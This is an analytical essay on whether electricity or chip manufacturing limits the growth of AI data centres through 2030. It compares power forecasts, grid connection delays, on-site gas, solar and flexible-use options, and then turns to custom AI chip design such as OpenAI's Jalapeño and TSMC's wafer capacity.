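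By the end of 2025, leading-edge wafer output and CoWoS capacity had both grown faster than the top of the ranges in Epoch's study. If the study's power estimate was right, this faster growth supports its conclusion that power would run short before chips.

### How much power the largest systems would need

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, projected the power needs of the leading AI computing clusters by extending past trends. The number of chips in the leading cluster had been growing 1.6-fold a year, and at that rate it would reach about 2 million in 2030. The paper estimated that this cluster would need $200 billion of hardware and 9 GW of power.

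The forecast can be reproduced from one site's figures. In 2025 xAI, Musk's AI company, expanded its Colossus site in Memphis to 200,000 chips and planned to draw 300 MW from the grid. If the number of chips grows 1.6-fold a year for five years, it reaches 2.1 million in 2030. Power in such clusters had been doubling every year, and five doublings of 300 MW give 9.6 GW. Power grows faster than the number of chips because each new chip draws more, so the forecast implies that average power per chip rises from 1.5 kW in 2025 to about 4.5 kW in 2030.

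Pilz and colleagues also checked whether the world could make enough chips. Using Epoch AI's growth rates, they estimated that the world would produce between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, and that the leading cluster would need between 1% and 27% of them. They concluded that a cluster of this size was feasible if production kept growing at the estimated rate. The top of their range leaves less room, since a single customer would take more than a quarter of the world's annual output.

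In August 2025 Epoch AI returned to the subject with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) projects that the largest training run will need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Its formula is

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in chip efficiency).

Compute was growing fourfold a year, while runs were getting 26% longer and chips 40% more efficient, so power was growing by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, a year. The forecast assumed that efficiency would improve by 33% to 52% a year and that runs would lengthen by only 10% to 20%, because many already lasted about 100 days and companies want to release models before their rivals do. Repeated random draws from these ranges and from a range for compute growth gave power growth of 2.2-fold to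 2.9-fold a year, starting from about 100 MW.

EPRI's forecast does not account for any limit on the supply of electricity. The report says it is unclear whether 10 GW training runs will be possible by 2030, even spread over several sites. It also warns that the factors in the forecast depend on one another. If companies can't make runs longer, they may build larger clusters or accept slower growth in compute.

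Aschenbrenner's 100 GW is far above all of these figures, mostly because he assumed that computing equal to one H100 would always need 1 kW. Dividing 100 GW by Epoch's factor of 24, which accounts for better chips, shorter number formats and longer runs, gives about 4 GW. The other projections are closer together, at 6, 9, and 4 to 16 GW, but they share much of the same data on past growth, so they don't independently confirm one another.

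EPRI also used four methods to project the power capacity of all AI data centres in 2030. It started from 10 GW worldwide in 2025 and assumed that half would be in the United States.

| What EPRI extended | Growth a year | World in 2030 | United States in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power needs of installed Nvidia chips | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| AI chip production, with an aggressive expansion | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW |
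| Hyperscalers' capital spending, at its 2025 growth rate | 40% | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending, as forecast by Bloomberg Intelligence | 5% | 60 GW | 30 GW |

RAND, an American policy research institute, had published a much higher forecast earlier in 2025. In *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim projected that AI data centres worldwide could need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. EPRI reports that RAND started from 10.7 GW at the beginning of 2025 and used the same 70% annual growth in chip production as the second row of the table. Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from the early years. At 70% annual growth, 10 GW becomes about 29 GW after two years and 49 GW after three, well short of RAND's 68 GW.

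These forecasts can't show that power will run short before chips, though they are often cited as evidence that power will run short. RAND's forecast and the first two rows of EPRI's table convert a growing stock of chips into gigawatts, so they assume the chips will be made. The other two rows start from spending, about half of which goes on chips. If chip production grew more slowly than assumed, the forecast demand for electricity would be lower. The forecasts do show that if chip makers kept up, the industry would need 30 to 70 GW in the United States by 2030, up from roughly 5 GW of AI capacity in 2025.

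### How a data centre gets grid power

A developer who wants grid power asks the local utility for a connection of a given size at a given site. The utility's engineers then model the network with the new load added and check whether any line, transformer or power plant would be overloaded when demand is highest. This connection study lists the equipment the utility must add and its cost. Requests wait in an interconnection queue, partly because the result for one project depends on whether the projects ahead of it go forward.

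Once the two sides have signed a contract, the utility builds a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of the transmission line to a level the site can use. If the lines that feed the area are full, the utility or another company has to build new ones. If the region is also short of generation, someone has to build power plants, which must go through their own queue before they can connect.

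Reports often confuse the queue of power plants waiting to connect to the grid with the queue of customers, such as data centres, waiting for a connection. The wait of about five years that Epoch AI gave in 2024 is the American average for new power plants. A data centre's wait can be much shorter where the lines and plants have spare capacity, or longer where they don't.

| Step | Reported wait | Whether money shortens it |
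|---|---|---|
| Grid queue in busy markets | six years or more (S&P Global) | Only by buying a site that already has a connection |
| Queue for new power plants | five years on average (Epoch AI, 2024) | Very little |
| New transmission line | about 10 years (Epoch AI, 2024) | The construction, but not the permits or the route |
| Transformer | up to two years (Epoch AI, 2024) | Yes, by ordering early, paying more or adding factories |
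| Substation | depends largely on its transformers | Yes, if the developer pays for equipment early |

The waits partly overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. A utility can order transformers while regulators are still considering a line, and many connections need no new long-distance line.

The six-year figure comes from S&P Global, a financial data company. It also reports that Dominion Energy, the utility for much of northern Virginia, has 70 GW of connection requests waiting. That is three times as much as in early 2025, and more than EPRI expected AI data centres to use nationwide by 2030 under three of its four methods. Northern Virginia, the world's densest cluster of data centres, had about 5 GW connected when Epoch wrote its 2024 study.

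Most of the 70 GW will probably never be built, because developers can ask several utilities for power for the same data centre and build wherever they get it first. The queue for power plants is similarly inflated. It held 1,480 GW in Epoch's 2024 count, more than the combined capacity of every plant in the country, but developers eventually withdrew most such projects. Speculative requests still slow down serious ones, because engineers have to study them. Money does help here, since utilities can reduce the number of speculative requests by asking for large deposits that only well-funded developers can pay.

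### Whether a slow grid means a power limit

A slow grid limits AI only if the other ways of getting power are slow too. A company can use whichever source gives it enough power soonest, so the average wait for a grid connection poorly predicts how soon the richest buyers can get power.

Some companies buy existing power. Amazon acquired a data centre campus beside a 2.5 GW nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with a contract for up to 960 MW. Two utilities challenged the deal, arguing that it let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs, and asked for a 300 MW cap. Aschenbrenner wondered whether technology companies would start buying aluminium smelters for their power contracts; one smelter he cited uses 930 MW. Such purchases can save one company years of waiting, but they don't add to the electricity supply and can't meet a whole industry's needs for long.

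Developers can also split training among sites that each have some spare power. Epoch AI estimated that the signals needed to update a model would take about 110 milliseconds over an 11,000 km fibre loop linking the main American data centre regions, which allows 240 million updates in 300 days. It concluded that this was enough for training runs far beyond 2e29 FLOP, provided companies laid enough fibre. Google had already trained a Gemini model across data centres in more than one metropolitan area. EPRI reports that Google had also linked training sites 15 to 50 miles apart, though sites that close may still depend on the same regional grid. Inference, which means running finished models for customers, does not need a giant site.

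A data centre may also connect to the grid sooner if its operator agrees to use less electricity at the busiest times, because the utility doesn't have to build for its full demand then. S&P Global reports that an Nvidia system cut power use by 25% during grid emergencies without interrupting critical work. American power plants produced 477 GW on average in 2023 from about 1,200 GW of capacity. Much of the gap is due to wind and solar plants producing less when there is little wind or sun, but some of it is capacity that is idle outside the peaks.

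Companies could also build abroad. Epoch noted that Chinese power companies had installed more than 1,000 GW in a decade and that the United Arab Emirates had a quick approval process. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build faster because he expected developers to go to the Middle East otherwise, which he considered a security risk. Export controls and security concerns restrict building abroad, but a power shortage in Virginia does not by itself limit AI computing elsewhere.

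The route with the most potential in the United States is to build new power plants for data centres, on site or nearby. Epoch estimated in 2024 that builders could finish gas and solar plants in under two years, not counting some of the planning and permits. Even if AI developers paid for every gas plant themselves, including carbon capture, building and running the plants would add only about 20% to their spending on chips.

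In 2024 Epoch expected that share to rise to 40% by 2030, because computing per dollar was improving faster than computing per watt, so each dollar spent on chips would need more power. A year later EPRI assumed that the two were improving at similar rates and that the power needed per dollar would stay about the same. Under either assumption, electricity would cost less than the chips it ran.

Power is not clearly slower to expand than chip production, judging by these building times. Epoch allowed three to five years for a large expansion of power, and TSMC took 1,300 days, or about three and a half years, to bring its first Arizona fab into production.

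The answer then depends on whether companies can get the equipment for new power plants, and the early forecasts were too hopeful about this. Aschenbrenner expected that building enough turbines would be hard but feasible. By 2026 the wait for the largest gas turbines had reached six years, as the commentator Philipp Dubach reported in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, and manufacturers had sold their output through 2027. Dubach counts the power limit among Aschenbrenner's successful predictions. The six-year wait does make that limit more likely, but buyers willing to pay more could still get smaller generators. xAI doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips before its full grid supply arrived by running gas generators on the site.

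## Late 2025: idle chips, on-site power plants and the price of electricity

The best-known evidence for the argument that power would run out before chips came in November 2025, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, appeared on the BG2 podcast with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, the host asked whether they agreed with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there would be no surplus of computing power for two or three years. Nadella answered that his biggest problem was power, and finishing buildings close to it fast enough. He said a company that failed at this could have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was already his problem.

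Nadella said Microsoft lacked "warm shells" as well as electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* explains these as data centre buildings that already have power and the other services that servers need. A company can run short of them because the utility connects them late, the builders finish late, or the company orders them too late. Nadella did not say which of these caused the shortage, how many chips were idle, for how long, or at which sites.

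Microsoft may have caused part of the shortage itself, by slowing its data centre construction in the spring of 2025 and so having fewer finished halls in November. This could apply only to halls that were already well advanced in the spring, since Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build. Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) takes Nadella's remark as the explanation for the slowdown, which is that Microsoft could not get power.

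Still, Nadella had no obvious reason to advertise idle chips, so his remark is good evidence that Microsoft, one of the world's largest chip buyers, was short of data centers with power. It is weak evidence that chips were plentiful across the industry, because memory supply was still limiting the output of AI chips in the same months.

Others soon turned the remark into a general rule. Power Magazine's January 2026 commentary *AI's Power Crunch* cites Nadella as warning that electricity, not chips, is the real limit on AI. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* takes as a premise, rather than a finding, that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. Two academics who spoke to Live Science were more careful. One of them, Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School in Barcelona, says in *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* that there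 is enough energy overall but a shortage of reliable capacity in the right place at the right time.

### The case against a power limit

On 17 December 2025 Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. In its 2024 study, Epoch had named power as the most likely first limit.

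Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, made a similar case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026. In the episode, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he argues that electricity is a small part of what AI computing costs, that buyers can choose among many kinds of generator, and that the grid has spare capacity for most of the year. He thinks the supply chains for power equipment are much simpler than those for chips.

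His argument about cost is easy to check. A site that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). At $50 a megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $0.44 billion. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, put the rent for 1 GW of computing power at $10 billion to $13 billion a year, and Dylan Patel himself used roughly $10 billion. So the electricity costs 3.4% to 4.4% as much as the rent, and doubling its price would add about another $0.44 billion a year.

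That slightly understates the bill, because Dylan Patel counts only the power that the servers draw. He says cooling and electrical losses add 20% to 30%, which raises the electricity cost to between $0.53 billion and $0.57 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would then add an amount equal to 4% to 6% of the rent. This is consistent with his estimate that doubling the price would raise the cost of owning and running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. Epoch AI's 2024 figure of 1,700 watts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, gives an increase of 8.5 cents an hour.

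A site that opens six months late loses $5 billion to $6.5 billion in rent. Doubling the price of electricity would add $2.6 billion to $2.8 billion, or about three months' rent, over the five years that Patel's cost estimate assumes the chips last. A company with idle chips should therefore pay double for electricity if that gets the site running more than about three months sooner.

But the $5 billion figure assumes that the company has already bought the chips. If it can postpone buying them, it also postpones most of the cost and loses only its margin. Patel puts the margin on a typical H100 contract at about 35%, which would make the loss from a six-month delay about $1.7 billion. That is less than doubled electricity prices would cost over five years. Paying heavily for speed makes most sense for a company that, like Nadella's, already has chips in a warehouse.

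AI developers may have a stronger reason to pay to avoid delays than the companies that rent computing power to them. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report that Patel co-wrote, estimates that Anthropic earns tens of billions of dollars a year per gigawatt from selling access to its models. If so, a six-month delay to one gigawatt would cost a developer at least $10 billion in sales, though the developer would save the rent for those months.

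### What the same money buys on the chip side

The price example shows that AI companies can afford expensive electricity, but not that electricity supply is easier to expand than chip supply, because they can afford expensive chips too. A company with a powered hall and no chips forgoes the same $10 billion or more a year as a company with chips and no power. Which supply is easier to expand depends on whether paying more increases output, and how soon.

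Epoch AI's list of lead times gives two to three years for a very large data centre or power plant costing $10 billion to $30 billion, and about two years for a major fab upgrade costing $30 billion. On those figures, a chip company can respond to extra money at least as fast as a power company, but building times alone do not show which supply is easier to expand.

Patel's argument that the power supply can expand rests more on the number of suppliers. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of equipment that generates electricity from gas. A buyer who can't get the best machine can "just be inefficient," as Patel put it, and pay more for fuel, which matters little when electricity is 5% of the rent. Buyers of leading-edge chips have far less choice because they depend on TSMC and ASML.

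A late buyer can also get a turbine more easily than an EUV machine. Patel says that people who foresaw the power shortage reserved turbines from Siemens, Mitsubishi and GE Vernova between 2023 and 2025, and can now charge a premium for them. A data centre developer with enough money can therefore jump the queue. Patel doubts that ASML would accept $1 billion for the right to buy ten EUV machines two years later. But reselling a turbine only moves it from one buyer to another. It adds to the electricity supply only if the high price leads manufacturers to make more.

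Rents for older chips suggest that chips were still scarce in early 2026. Patel reported that AI developers had signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s, by then more than three years old, at up to $2.40 an hour, compared with a typical price of about $2 in 2024. The newer B200 does about 1.6 times as much computing per watt, by Shiller's figures, so if power had been the only shortage, owners of powered halls would have replaced their H100s with newer chips and H100 rents would have fallen. This test is rough, because swapping chips takes time and can require new cooling, but rising H100 rents are hard to reconcile with a general surplus of newer chips.

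### Large gas plants

Most companies that want to avoid waiting for the grid start with natural gas. The cheapest and most efficient gas plant is the combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in one turbine and uses the exhaust heat to make steam that drives a second. Patel puts its cost at about $1,500 per kilowatt of capacity, or about $1.5 billion for a 1 GW plant.

Only GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi make the turbines for these plants. Together they can produce about 60 GW of turbines a year, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Dwarkesh Patel recalled in the interview. Data centres get only some of that. Ontiveros and colleagues report that the wait for a gas turbine has grown from about 18 months to three or four years. The wait for the transformer that connects the plant's generator to high-voltage lines has grown by as much.

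A new gas plant therefore takes at least four years to develop instead of the usual two or so, and a combined-cycle plant can take six. Aschenbrenner's estimate of about two years for an efficient gas plant was reasonable before the turbine shortage. A company that ordered a combined-cycle plant in late 2025 would probably wait longer for it than TSMC took to bring its first Arizona fab into production.

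Ontiveros and colleagues expect American power companies to add less than 10 GW of gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027, because satellite images show too few plants at an advanced stage of construction. Extra spending can't raise that figure much, since a plant opening in 2027 has to be well under way already.

The turbine shortage is also not the only problem. In PJM, the largest American grid, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects since 2020 after signing connection agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas. They gave up mainly because authorities refused permits, equipment came late or they could not raise the money. Between January 2023 and January 2026, permits accounted for 29% of the changes to project milestones and supply-chain delays for 23%. Aschenbrenner's worry about permits was well founded, but supply-chain delays were nearly as large a problem, and factories could fix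 those.

The order backlog is harder to judge. Patel says data centres have ordered hundreds of gigawatts of generating equipment from the 16 gas manufacturers. At 60 GW a year, the three large turbine makers would need more than three years to build 200 GW, though other companies will make some of the equipment. Some of the orders are probably speculative, like many of the requests in the grid queues. By June 2026 SemiAnalysis reported many more turbines for sale on the secondary market, and it had already warned its clients that orders might have reached a temporary peak.

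### Smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells

The shortage is worst for the large turbines, so data centre developers have turned to smaller machines such as aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to generate electricity. The developer Crusoe has applied for an air permit for up to 933 MW of gas generation at its Goodnight campus in Texas. Ontiveros and colleagues expect about 665 MW of it to come from 19 GE Vernova turbines of about 35 MW each. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, has also started to make turbines for data centres.

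Reciprocating engines burn fuel in cylinders, as car and truck engines do. Patel counts about ten manufacturers of medium-speed engines and thinks car and truck engine factories with spare capacity could make more. Nebius, a cloud company, is using ship engines to power a data centre for Microsoft in New Jersey. Fuel cells, which Bloom Energy makes, turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Patel says they cost a little more than a combined-cycle plant, and Bloom can expand production quickly because a new production line soon pays for itself.

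These options can cost up to $3,500 per kilowatt, by Patel's estimate, or $2,000 more than a combined-cycle plant. A site with 1 GW of servers needs about 1.25 GW of power, so its plant could cost an extra $2.5 billion. That is about three months of rent at $10 billion a year, so the more expensive equipment is worth buying if it arrives a year earlier.

How much sooner on-site power arrives than a grid connection is less certain. Ontiveros and colleagues say that data centre developers mostly ask for on-site power to start in 2027 or 2028, while promised grid connections often slip towards 2030. The 2027 and 2028 dates are buyers' requests, and suppliers may miss them. *The Great Power Up*, by the American law firm Foley & Lardner, describes the markets for gas turbines and reciprocating engines as even tighter than the market for transformers. This contradicts Patel's account that engines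 are easy to get, though they can both be right for different buyers. Ontiveros and colleagues note that data centre operators are buying up engines and fuel cells directly, which leaves fewer for utilities and other customers.

Developers also save money and time by accepting less reliable power. A grid pools many plants, so the failure of one rarely cuts anyone off, but a data centre that makes its own electricity needs its own spare machines. The industry used to aim for power 99.999% of the time, or about five minutes without it a year. Backup generators for a grid-connected site cost about $1 million per megawatt. Some AI companies now accept much less reliability. Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's own AI data centres aim for 99%, or about 88 hours without power a year, and have no backup generators.

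On-site gas plants still need air pollution permits. Patel called these permits a challenge, but said that the Trump administration had made them easier to get and that Texas imposed fewer obstacles than most places. xAI ran into trouble over permits in Memphis and built a power plant across the state line. Ontiveros and colleagues say that many leading developers now plan sites with 5 GW or more of on-site power in Texas because permits are easier to get there. Some of these plans show no sign of being built. But the developer of a new site, like TSMC, can choose a place where permission is easier to get, which matters for the comparison with chips.

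All of these plants need people to install them. The 1.2 GW data centre that Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 workers at its peak, according to Dwarkesh Patel. At that rate, 100 GW would need about 400,000 workers, and he put the number of electricians in the US at 800,000. Dylan Patel called labour a "humongous" constraint. He expects electricians' wages to double or triple, and factories in Asia to build larger sections of data centres so that fewer people have to work on site. Higher wages can quickly attract electricians from other jobs, but training new ones takes years. The shortage also delays the data centre buildings, whatever powers them, including Nadella's warm shells.

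### Solar power with batteries

Solar panels and batteries don't depend on turbine makers, and factories already mass-produce both. In Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current 'race' for power*, Jigar Shah, who ran the Energy Department's loan office under President Biden, says that solar and storage are the only way to meet the growth in demand. Neil Chatterjee, an energy regulator from President Trump's first term, agrees but thinks the country will need some gas too. Shah now runs an advisory firm for green businesses, so he has a business interest in solar and storage.

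Solar power is hard to rely on for AI chips because they run day and night. A solar farm in a sunny place might produce a fifth of its maximum output on average, so a site that needs 1 GW around the clock would need at least 5 GW of panels. It would also need about 14 GWh of batteries to get through a 14-hour night, and more for a run of cloudy days. A developer would probably use gas generators for the worst days and solar to save fuel.

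Solar farms and batteries help the grid less than their size suggests, for a similar reason. Grid planners count only the output they can rely on when supply is tightest, which they call accredited capacity. Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add more than 20 GW of solar and more than 20 GW of batteries each year, but they expect accredited capacity from all sources to grow by barely 15 GW a year. Solar farms in a region all produce at about the same time, so each new one adds less in the evening, when the grid is short. Four-hour batteries help at first, but once there are enough of them, the remaining risk comes from longer shortages. In some congested parts of Texas, planners give new solar farms no credit when they calculate how much reliable capacity the area needs.

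### Spare capacity on the existing grid

The policy writer Dean Ball argues in *Out of Thin Air*, published in Hyperdimensional, that data centres should use the grid's spare capacity and cut their own use when demand peaks, because he expects turbines, transformers and transmission lines to remain scarce for several years.

Ball relies on an estimate by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University. They calculated that American grids could serve 76 GW of new demand without new power plants if the new customers cut their use by the equivalent of 0.25% of the year, or about 22 hours. The average cut would last 1.7 hours. EPRI's highest projection for all AI data centres in the United States in 2030 was 70 GW.

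Losing 22 hours of computing a year would cost a 1 GW site $25 million to $33 million in rent, far less than a six-month delay would cost. A battery could cover many of the interruptions. Patel estimates even more spare capacity, 20% of a grid of about 1,000 GW, but he assumes that someone builds enough batteries or rarely used plants to cover the peaks. He added that the regulation would not be easy.

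Patel's 20% is available only outside peak hours, so it does not contradict his own firm's June forecast, which estimates how much demand the grid can serve at its busiest moment. In that forecast, Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that American grids have almost no room left for new customers and will fall short by 2027. In its auction for 2027 and 2028, PJM secured 14.4% more capacity than it expected to need at the peak, short of its 20% target.

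Rules are the main obstacle to using the spare capacity. Utilities generally plan equipment on the assumption that a data centre will draw its full load when the grid is most strained. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* notes that markets already reward power plants for cutting output when there is too much electricity, but nothing similar encourages large customers to cut demand when there is too little. The resulting delays are one reason companies build their own power plants. The spare capacity must also be on lines that reach the data centre, and Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that connections are a tighter limit than generation, with a median wait of 55 months by 2023.

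Texas has begun to change its rules. Since July 2026, a data centre there can connect at its full requested size if it lets the grid operator, ERCOT, reduce its use when the lines are full. For example, a 150 MW site might have to drop to 100 MW until the utility builds more lines. Under a second arrangement, a 1,000 MW site could agree never to take more than 100 MW from the grid and generate the rest itself. ERCOT says this lets a site run more of its equipment sooner, but does not claim that it speeds up the connection.

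Flexible use has technical limits too. The US energy secretary's advisory board, SEAB, found that operators can send some inference work to regions where the grid is less busy, with little effect on users when answers can be slightly slower. But eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that the board still saw a need for firm power, which is available at any time. Ontiveros and colleagues think flexible use could free tens of gigawatts, but they expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to prevent wide adoption in the near term.

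### Training across several sites

In October 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI returned to the idea of splitting a training run and outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The sites would need a little over 0.8 GW each on average. They thought developers would probably build single sites of several gigawatts before splitting runs this way.

Epoch found in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre had doubled in size every ten months since mid-2024. This was slower than the tenfold growth every two years that Aschenbrenner had projected, but companies were still finding power for sites of record size.

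Spreading out a training run matters less for total AI capacity than the run's size suggests. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that training, experiments and inference each use about a third of AI's electricity. Splitting a run also does not reduce the electricity it needs.

The table below sets out the options. The costs are Patel's, and most of the waits come from Ontiveros and colleagues.

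| Option | Cost | Time until it supplies power | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas plant | about $1,500 per kW | four to six years | Three turbine makers, with waits of three to four years |
| Smaller turbines and engines | up to $3,500 per kW | buyers are asking for 2027 or 2028 | Competition for equipment, air permits |
| Fuel cells | a little above a combined-cycle plant | buyers are asking for 2027 or 2028 | How fast makers such as Bloom can expand |
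| Solar with batteries | falling, and higher for round-the-clock power | under two years to build, plus planning (Epoch AI's 2024 estimate) | Night and cloudy days |
| Flexible grid connection | about 22 hours of lost use a year, or a battery | depends on the utility and its lines | Utility rules and full lines |
| Training across several sites | fibre links | as long as the sites take | The sites still need power |

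The faster sources of power cost more, and the cheapest large source is among the slowest to build. In *The Rise of AI*, the National Center for Energy Analytics, an American energy research group, expects gas turbines and engines to meet most of the new demand in the next two to five years, and new nuclear plants and long transmission lines to take five to ten. Money speeds up these slower projects least, but AI companies can do without them for the rest of the decade if enough turbines and engines arrive.

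### How much on-site power to expect

In the title of a June 2026 SemiAnalysis report, Ontiveros and colleagues ask whether on-site power for American data centres could pass 40 GW by 2028. They forecast that on-site plants will power well over half of new American data centres from 2028, and that the market for on-site power equipment will pass 50 GW a year by 2029.

They forecast that the United States will add 21 GW of data centres in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030, based on a count of individual buildings. They then use a database of 40,000 generating units to estimate how much of that the grid can serve. The grid gains only about 15 GW of reliable capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. Factories and other customers need some of it, so on-site power has to supply the rest of the data centres' demand.

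That makes the forecast very sensitive to how many data centres people build. If the grid could serve 20 GW of the 84 GW expected to be added in 2030, on-site plants would have to supply 64 GW. If companies built only 50 GW, on-site plants would need to supply 30 GW, less than half as much. The 84 GW expected in that one year exceeds EPRI's highest projection for the total capacity of American AI data centres in 2030, although SemiAnalysis counts other data centres too.

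SemiAnalysis also sells research to investors and companies in the industry, including the models behind this forecast. In the report, it promotes those models, cites its past successes and reserves its list of likely winners among equipment makers for paying subscribers. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, and the firm follows individual sites more closely than most outsiders. But predicting rapid growth in on-site power helps it sell research, and the grid still supplied most American data centres when the report came out.

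The Texas deals also add little new supply. The report finds about 2.9 GW of announced projects that place data centres beside power plants, nearly all of them existing plants. In the largest, Amazon will take power from the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, reaching the full 1.2 GW only by 2032. Texas regulators review such deals because they take power that the plants were already supplying to the grid. The data centre may get electricity sooner, but someone then has to build new supply for the other customers.

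## 2025 and 2026: more chip designers, and factories other than TSMC

The Texas power deals gave data centres electricity that other customers had been using. Much of the money spent on new AI chips in 2025 and 2026 similarly redirected existing capacity, because the new designers mostly ordered from TSMC, which was already making their competitors' chips. Nvidia and AMD own no fabs, and until late 2026 Intel used its newest process only for its own products. Whether these companies can add to the supply depends on how much more computing a good design gets from a wafer, and on whether designers will move to other foundries.

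### Designing an AI chip

A design team starts with the architecture, deciding which calculations the chip should do fastest, which number formats to use, how much memory to attach and how the chip will exchange data with its neighbours. Engineers then describe the circuits in a language made for hardware and simulate them to check that they work. In the next stage, physical design, software lays out the circuits as transistors and wires, following the rules of one foundry process. The team then sends the finished design to the foundry, a step called tape-out.

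The foundry makes a set of masks, the stencils that pattern each layer of the chip. A 3-nanometre wafer needs about 70, according to Dylan Patel. The first samples come back months later. If engineers find a fault that software can't work around, they have to correct the design, pay for new masks and wait again. Estimates of the cost of a leading-edge design are usually in the hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for engineers and design software. That is a few per cent of the price of a large fab, which is why many more companies can afford to design chips than to make them.

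Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, went through these steps unusually fast. OpenAI designed it with the chip company Broadcom and says the work took nine months from initial design to tape-out, with help from its own AI models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count from the first hiring in mid-2024 and get about 16 months, which they still call extremely fast. That puts tape-out in late 2025. Samples were running in OpenAI's laboratory by June 2026, and the company planned to install the first chips by the end of the year.

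Jalapeño therefore needed about two and a half years from the first hires to the first use. The average Taiwanese fab of the 2010s took 21 months to build, not counting permits and design. A new chip designer takes at least as long to set up as a factory, though it costs much less. An experienced team should finish its next chip sooner.

OpenAI also saved time by having other companies do some of the work. Broadcom turned the design into something a foundry could make and supplied the networking, while the manufacturer Celestica helped with boards and racks (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *OpenAI launches first in-house AI chip in partnership with Broadcom*). Google, Amazon and Meta buy similar help from Broadcom or its rival Marvell, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell*.

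The software for a new chip usually takes longer to develop than the chip itself. Programmers have to write a compiler, which translates AI models into instructions for the chip, and then tune hundreds of common operations by hand. They also have to make large groups of chips work together, and they can't finish any of this until they have real chips to test. Nvidia has been developing such software since 2007, and most AI programmers learned their jobs using it. A rival's chip may have specifications that match Nvidia's and still run a customer's model more slowly.

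OpenAI's task is easier than AMD's, because Jalapeño only has to run OpenAI's own language models well, while AMD has to support whatever models its customers use. However, a narrow design can become obsolete. Tesla made its Dojo chip the size of a whole wafer, and Patel thinks it is probably still the best chip for the image-recognition networks it was designed for. But it has no high-bandwidth memory and is poor at running transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Tesla cancelled the project and later restarted it.

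### New designers at the same foundry

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced three very large chip deals within about a month. Neowin's *OpenAI to design its own AI chips in new 10GW Broadcom partnership* gives their sizes.

| Announced | Supplier | Chips | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Nvidia | Nvidia's own systems | at least 10 GW |
| October 2025 | AMD | AMD Instinct GPUs | 6 GW |
| October 2025 | Broadcom | OpenAI's own design | 10 GW |

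OpenAI's deals with Nvidia and AMD involved investment or shares, unlike its deal with Broadcom, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI (2025) said Broadcom would start installing racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029.

These figures are intentions, and they total 26 GW. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that the American sites of Stargate, OpenAI's main data centre programme, would pass 9 GW by 2029. Only 0.3 GW was operating at the time. OpenAI also rents computing elsewhere, so the gap is narrower than it looks, but the deals don't show that anyone had reserved the wafers or the power. The first large installation of Jalapeño may be only 3% of the Broadcom deal. CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relays a December 2026 report of talks about 300 MW, with lenders discussing interest rates in the high teens. Reuters could not verify the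 report.

If the chips do arrive, TSMC will probably have to make nearly all of them. Patel estimates that 1 GW of Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres. If OpenAI's other chips need about as many per gigawatt, OpenAI's 26 GW would take 1.4 million wafers. That is four months of the world's leading-edge output at the rate Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025. OpenAI would need about the same number of wafers if it bought only Nvidia chips.

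Google's experience is better evidence that chip design was not what limited supply. Google had already developed several generations of its AI chip, the TPU, and in 2025 it agreed to supply about a million of the latest version, Ironwood, to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Patel, Google's managers realised only after that deal how fast demand for their own models was growing, and they asked TSMC to make more. TSMC offered perhaps 5% to 10% extra for 2026. Google has since had to fill some of its data centres with Nvidia GPUs because it can't get enough TPUs made.

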